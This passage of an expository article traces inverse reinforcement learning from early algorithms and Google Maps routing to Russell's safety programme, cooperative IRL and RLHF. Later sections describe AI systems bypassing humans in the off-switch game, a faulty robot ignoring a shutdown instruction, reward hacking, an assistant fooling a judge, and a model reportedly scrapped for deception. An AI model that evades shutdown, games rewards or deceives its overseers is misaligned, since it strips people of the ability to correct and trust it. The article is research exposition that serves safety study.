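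The algorithms can therefore work when the true reward is simple and the features can express it, but the experiments give much less evidence about harder cases. Each true reward had one special region, which suits a preference for simple rewards. When Amin and Singh later tried the first algorithm's selection rule on mazes with six rewarded squares, it made large errors even at its best settings. Ng and Russell's demonstrators were also computed optimal policies, which made none of the mistakes a person would make. Ng and Russell scored the inferred reward in the environment it came from, so the tests did not show whether it would carry over to a new one.

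### Matching the expert without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng no longer tried to recover the expert's true reward function. They sought only a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under that unknown function.

They kept the weighted sum of features, writing the weights as w. For any policy, they defined its feature expectations as the expected discounted total of each feature:

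$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

The value of the policy is then w·μ(π). In the two-state example, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 9), the discounted time it spends in each state. Any other policy with the totals (1, 9) earns exactly what the expert earns, whatever the two states are worth. If a policy π comes within a distance ε of the expert's totals μ_E, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the difference in value:

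$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

This holds for every w of length at most 1, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true w.

The algorithm resembles the third one from 2000. It finds the weights w under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats. Each search for weights is a quadratic program because the limit is now on the length of w. A support vector machine, a standard tool for classification, uses the same calculation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also had a proper stopping rule, which ends the search when the margin falls to ε. They proved that the number of rounds needed grows no faster than k log k, where k is the number of features.

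The search produces a set of policies. A person can look through them and pick a good one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities set so that the average totals match the expert's. The guarantee holds even if the expert isn't optimal, but it doesn't ensure better performance than a poor expert's.

The guarantee requires far more data than the method needed in simulation. With 64 features and γ = 0.99, it takes about 100,000 expert trajectories to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible value. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, about a tenth of which had rewards, and compared it with three ways of copying the expert directly. One of these took the expert's action wherever it had seen one and moved at random everywhere else. The reward-based method came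 close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, while the copying methods needed many more or never reached that level. The reward in this test could be expressed exactly using the features, which favoured the reward-based method.

Their driving test had no known reward. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes on a highway where it was always faster than the traffic. The features recorded which of five positions the car was in, including off-road on either side, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. They demonstrated five styles, including a "nice" one that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and then they picked a policy by inspection.

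The learned policies reproduced all five driving styles. The nasty demonstrator's discounted collision rate was about 12 per cent, and its imitator's was about 13 per cent. The weights mostly made sense too, but the fifth style shows why they are weak evidence about motives. In that style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The selected policy came from weights that gave collisions a small positive reward, whereas a driver who truly ignored other cars would give them zero weight. The imitation was still good because the weight on staying in the middle lane was more than eighty times as large.

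### Experts who make mistakes

Matching feature totals leaves an ambiguity of its own. Many different mixtures of behaviour can have the same totals, particularly when the demonstrator is not optimal, and some of them favour certain paths for no reason in the data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled this with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, they chose the one with the most entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond the match itself. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is then

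$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{R(\zeta')}}$$

where R(ζ) is the total reward along the path. Suppose a driver can choose among routes of 10, 11 and 15 minutes, and each minute costs one unit of reward. The model predicts that the driver takes them about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the time. One trip by the 11-minute route is then unremarkable, whereas under Ng and Russell's strict optimality it would have ruled out the true reward.

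Fitting the weights is also straightforward. Each step adjusts them in the direction of the expert's feature totals minus the totals the model predicts, so the fitting stops when the two match. When each action has only one possible outcome, the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

Ziebart and colleagues designed the method for real driving data, which is noisy. In the companion paper *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), they trained a model on more than 100,000 miles driven by over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from the first part of a trip. The maximum-entropy model predicted routes better than several earlier methods in their comparison.

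The practical formula in the 2008 paper handles chance outcomes only approximately, because it assumes that randomness in the environment has little effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, makes each choice depend only on what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

The reward is still not unique, because the entropy principle selects one distribution over paths and several rewards can produce that distribution. Gleave and Toyer note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to different actions only in states the expert never visited. Testing on more trips of the same kind can't detect such errors.

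### Route preferences in Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) also applied inverse reinforcement learning to routes, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They treated the world's road network as an MDP with about 200 million states, where each state is a stretch of road and each action is a turn onto another. They trained on 110 million trips from a two-week period. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published real-world application they knew of.

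The reward for each stretch of road combined a neural network's score, based on features such as predicted travel time, surface and speed limit, with an adjustment specific to that stretch. These adjustments account for almost all of the model's 360 million parameters. The learning algorithm combined older methods and assumed that people choose noisily among all the possibilities for the next several turns, then take the best path from there. Ten steps of noisy choice gave the best routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than with the maximum-entropy method.

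The main measure was strict: how often the recommended route matched the one the traveller took, from start to finish.

| Method | Driving, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities | Driving, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Learned reward, simple linear form | 45.5% | 49.4% | not tested |
| Learned reward, full model | 50.3% | 55.6% | 49.6% |

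The published improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is relative to the hand-tuned system. In absolute terms, it is about 7 percentage points for driving worldwide and 11 for mopeds and scooters, which had no worldwide data. This is a large gain for a mature product, although the best model still differed somewhere from the driver's route on half of all trips. The choice of learning algorithm made little difference once the reward was this detailed. The full model beat the next-best inverse reinforcement learning method by less than half a per cent.

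Learning a reward had a practical advantage here that Ng and Russell would have recognised. Google can compute the reward of every stretch of road once, store it, and use an ordinary shortest-path search for any start and destination. A copied policy would have to specify what to do at every junction for every possible destination. The reward therefore transferred from the trips in the data to new trips on the same roads, but models trained in one region did worse in others. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but rewards fitted to local quirks of the map would produce the same pattern.

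In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, and the old system sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned to give the gated stretch a large positive reward. That fixed the recommendation, but the reward compensates for an error in the map and doesn't reflect a preference for that stretch. If someone corrected the map without retraining the model, it would start sending drivers towards the road for no good reason.

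Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences", even after they removed poor-quality trips. People were also using the app's navigation during these trips, so some of the recorded preferences may be the app's own earlier suggestions. A reward that predicts what drivers do is good enough for recommending routes, even if it doesn't describe what they want. To test whether it does, someone would have to change the roads or the map and see whether the predictions still held.

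## From inferring rewards to Russell's work on AI safety

Ng and Russell wanted to infer rewards partly because suitable ones are hard to write down. Russell later saw this difficulty as a safety problem, because the more capable a machine is, the more damage it does by pursuing a badly written objective. In a harmless example from the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell proposed that machines learn their objective from people instead of relying on a written one.

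### Why inferring the reward is not enough

A robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer people's reward function from watching them, and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell pointed out two flaws in this plan in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which cites Ng and Russell's work as its starting point.

The first flaw is that if a robot adopts a coffee drinker's reward function, it will try to get coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

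The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts optimally, as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and let it make a few bad cups.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turned the problem into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both may do so because it raises their shared reward. In 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues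 had proposed a similar model of a machine helping a person with a hidden goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment, which left out any incentive for the person to teach.

Games in which players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Here only θ is private, which allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives the human a rule of the form "if θ is this, do that". The hidden state is the state of the world together with θ, so the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering past events. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that the two players can agree on their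 strategies beforehand.

They also proved that acting optimally in isolation can be suboptimal in this game. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49:

- **The human acts as if alone** and makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this kind of expert concludes that θ is below 0.5. If it began with all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.
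- **The human teaches** by making one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

An experiment tested the same idea on a grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of the time while the robot watched and applied maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. One kind of human collected as much reward as possible. The other gave up some reward to make its path's feature totals resemble those the robot would expect from the true reward. Over 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the teaching human produced better results on all three measures: the reward the robot lost, the error in the inferred weights,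 and the error in the predicted paths. The differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962, p < 0.0001). In one illustrated case, the reward-maximizing human went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. Both players were programs, so the experiment shows that teaching can help, but not that people teach this way.

A robot that ignores teaching can also be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac showed this with a block-building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). The human wants one of two shapes. For shape A the next block must go at the side, while for shape B it can go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure the human wants B, but the human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot using standard IRL assumes that someone who wanted B would do this half the time,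 so its probability for A rises only from 20 to 33 per cent. It goes on to build B, and no other move by the human would have stopped it. A robot that expects teaching assumes that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top to remove all doubt, so it concludes that the human wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning is enough for an optimal solution in a particular class of games, and tested it on this simple task.

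### The off-switch game

Being unsure of the objective can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models a robot that can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20. The human knows the action's true value and chooses rationally.

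| Robot's choice | If the action is good (70%) | If it is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a rational human never loses by waiting, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot useful information about its own objective, so the robot doesn't need a built-in drive to obey.

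The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human is Boltzmann-rational and allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent. Waiting is then worth 4.4, which still beats acting. But if the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only 7.2, so the robot bypasses the human. This is sometimes right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But bypassing the human is dangerous when the robot's confidence is mistaken.

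### Russell's three principles

Russell presented the general programme in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as three principles for designing machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The first principle corresponds to the shared reward in CIRL, and keeps the robot from wanting coffee for itself. The second gives the robot a reason not to disable its off switch. The third comes from inverse reinforcement learning, although "behaviour" now includes teaching, answering questions and pressing switches. The programme is based mainly at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell co-founded at Berkeley in 2016 and which helped fund the CIRL paper.

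In October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped its planned model GPT-6.1 Astra because tests had shown it to be deceptive, Russell said "I think it's about time", as quoted in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, he said that he had first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regretted it. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also denied that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. This fits the second principle, since a robot that is still uncertain has a reason to keep consulting people.

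### When the model of the human is wrong

To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone cannot supply this model. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy. Given the right planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The cat from the earlier example may like the kitchen and plan well, hate the kitchen and always pick the action that is worst for it, or have no preferences and go there regardless. Amin and Singh's remedy of watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the strange planners can explain the new behaviour too.

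Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the true preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both barely lengthens the program, so the explanation that the cat hates the kitchen is about as simple as the explanation that it likes it. An explanation with no preferences can be simpler than the true one, since a realistic account of human biases takes a long program. Part of this argument is informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they had to assume a "reasonable" one.

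Their own remedy was to add "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. For example, if a chess player gives away a queen for nothing, spectators assume it was a blunder and not a wish to lose. Ng and Russell's assumption of optimality was already a strong normative assumption. The objection therefore holds against a machine that relies on behaviour and simplicity alone, but not against one whose designers supply reasonable assumptions about human error.

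Those assumptions still have to be accurate. Suppose someone would be better off by 1 unit if they got up at six, but they press the snooze button ten mornings in a row. Under the Boltzmann model with σ = 1, ten snoozes in a row are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely if the person instead prefers sleeping in by 1 unit. The model can represent random mistakes but not a bad habit. Researchers have therefore developed models that allow for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning or giving too much weight to the immediate future. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce them.

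In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how accurate the model has to be. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If either the assumed discount factor or the assumed transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between unrelated rewards.

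Potential shaping explains why a small error in the discount factor can matter so much. Shaping terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) don't affect behaviour if γ is the agent's real discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.90 and the real value is 0.89, a shaping term that seems harmless to the observer gives the agent an extra incentive of 0.01Φ(s′). Since the potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, this incentive can outweigh the true reward.

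These are worst-case results. An algorithm biased towards small rewards may never choose such an extreme potential. Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny changes in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, but their proof relies on agents they consider unlikely, which are almost indifferent to everything. The Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models tolerate several other kinds of error, while the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none. Skalse and Abate recommend testing inferred rewards carefully, combining IRL with other kinds of data, and using planners that allow for a mistaken reward.

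An error in the robot's reward model can also remove its reason to obey. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey considered a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human does can change its choice, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it takes an action worth −50. This makes the expected value of using the robot negative even if everything else goes perfectly.

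The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey showed that a hard-coded shutdown command brings the expected value back up to 0.9 in this game, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. He concluded that safety should rest on something small enough to verify rather than on the robot's entire model being right.

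*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) partly addresses the problem of badly written rewards. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the environment they had in mind. If a designer tests a garden robot on grass and gravel and never mentions ponds, the robot can infer that the written reward is informative about grass and gravel but not about water, and plan a route around the pond. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this method reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a written reward, in the original experiments. The method wouldn't fix Carey's sign error if the true reward were missing from the set of rewards the robot considers.

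Using several kinds of feedback helps in a similar way. A person who keeps pressing snooze might also say they wish they got up earlier, and the robot can infer from the conflict that at least one of its assumptions is wrong. But the robot still needs a model of how honestly and accurately people report what they want.

### Human comparisons and language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models, also infers a reward from human choices. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

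$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula is the Boltzmann rule with two options, and also Ziebart and colleagues' formula for paths, with two answers in place of all possible paths. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Again, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences.

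RLHF differs from IRL mainly in its data. IRL learns from what a person does when pursuing a goal, whereas RLHF learns from a person's judgements of what a machine has done. Fitting the reward model therefore doesn't require a model of how the world responds to actions or of how well the person could do the task. RLHF also differs from CIRL in that developers usually treat the reward as the objective once they have fitted it, and nothing built into the language model keeps it uncertain about that reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) classes the fitted reward as a proxy for what the designer really wants.

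Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the field of language-model alignment from the perspective of IRL. The mathematics supports this, but the historical link is weaker. Christiano and colleagues (2017), whose paper on learning from human preferences led to modern RLHF, cited Ng and Russell for the case where demonstrations are available. For comparisons, they used a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry had published in 1952. CIRL, by contrast, descends directly from the 2000 paper, which it cites and which Russell also co-wrote.

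Some researchers apply IRL in the strict sense to language models, with human-written text as the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way gave more varied answers than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and still performed well.

### Assistance games at scale

For years researchers could solve assistance games, as CIRL is now more commonly called, only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell and Dragan, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

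A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, and another predicts the human's next action. A search procedure adapted from the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan.

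The system also needed a realistic simulated human to train with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with recordings of real players. The two that just maximised reward predicted people's actions very badly. One of these, which approximated Boltzmann rationality, finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. The best model for training assistants combined planning with imitation of human play, and finished 44 per cent.

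With that simulated human, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the human's block actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper cut them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The players were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others. This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it doesn't show that assistance games are better than RLHF, because the comparison covered only imitation, the stage before RLHF.

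Laidlaw and colleagues propose using the same method to train language models, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. They argue that this would reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the user would no longer earn a reward. But the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without any training. Its assistant lists several things the user might mean, estimates how much an answer to a question would improve its work, and asks only if the improvement is worth the user's trouble. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked only about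 a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct mistakes, it often acted first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The users were also language models, so the assistant has not been tested on the inconsistencies of real people.
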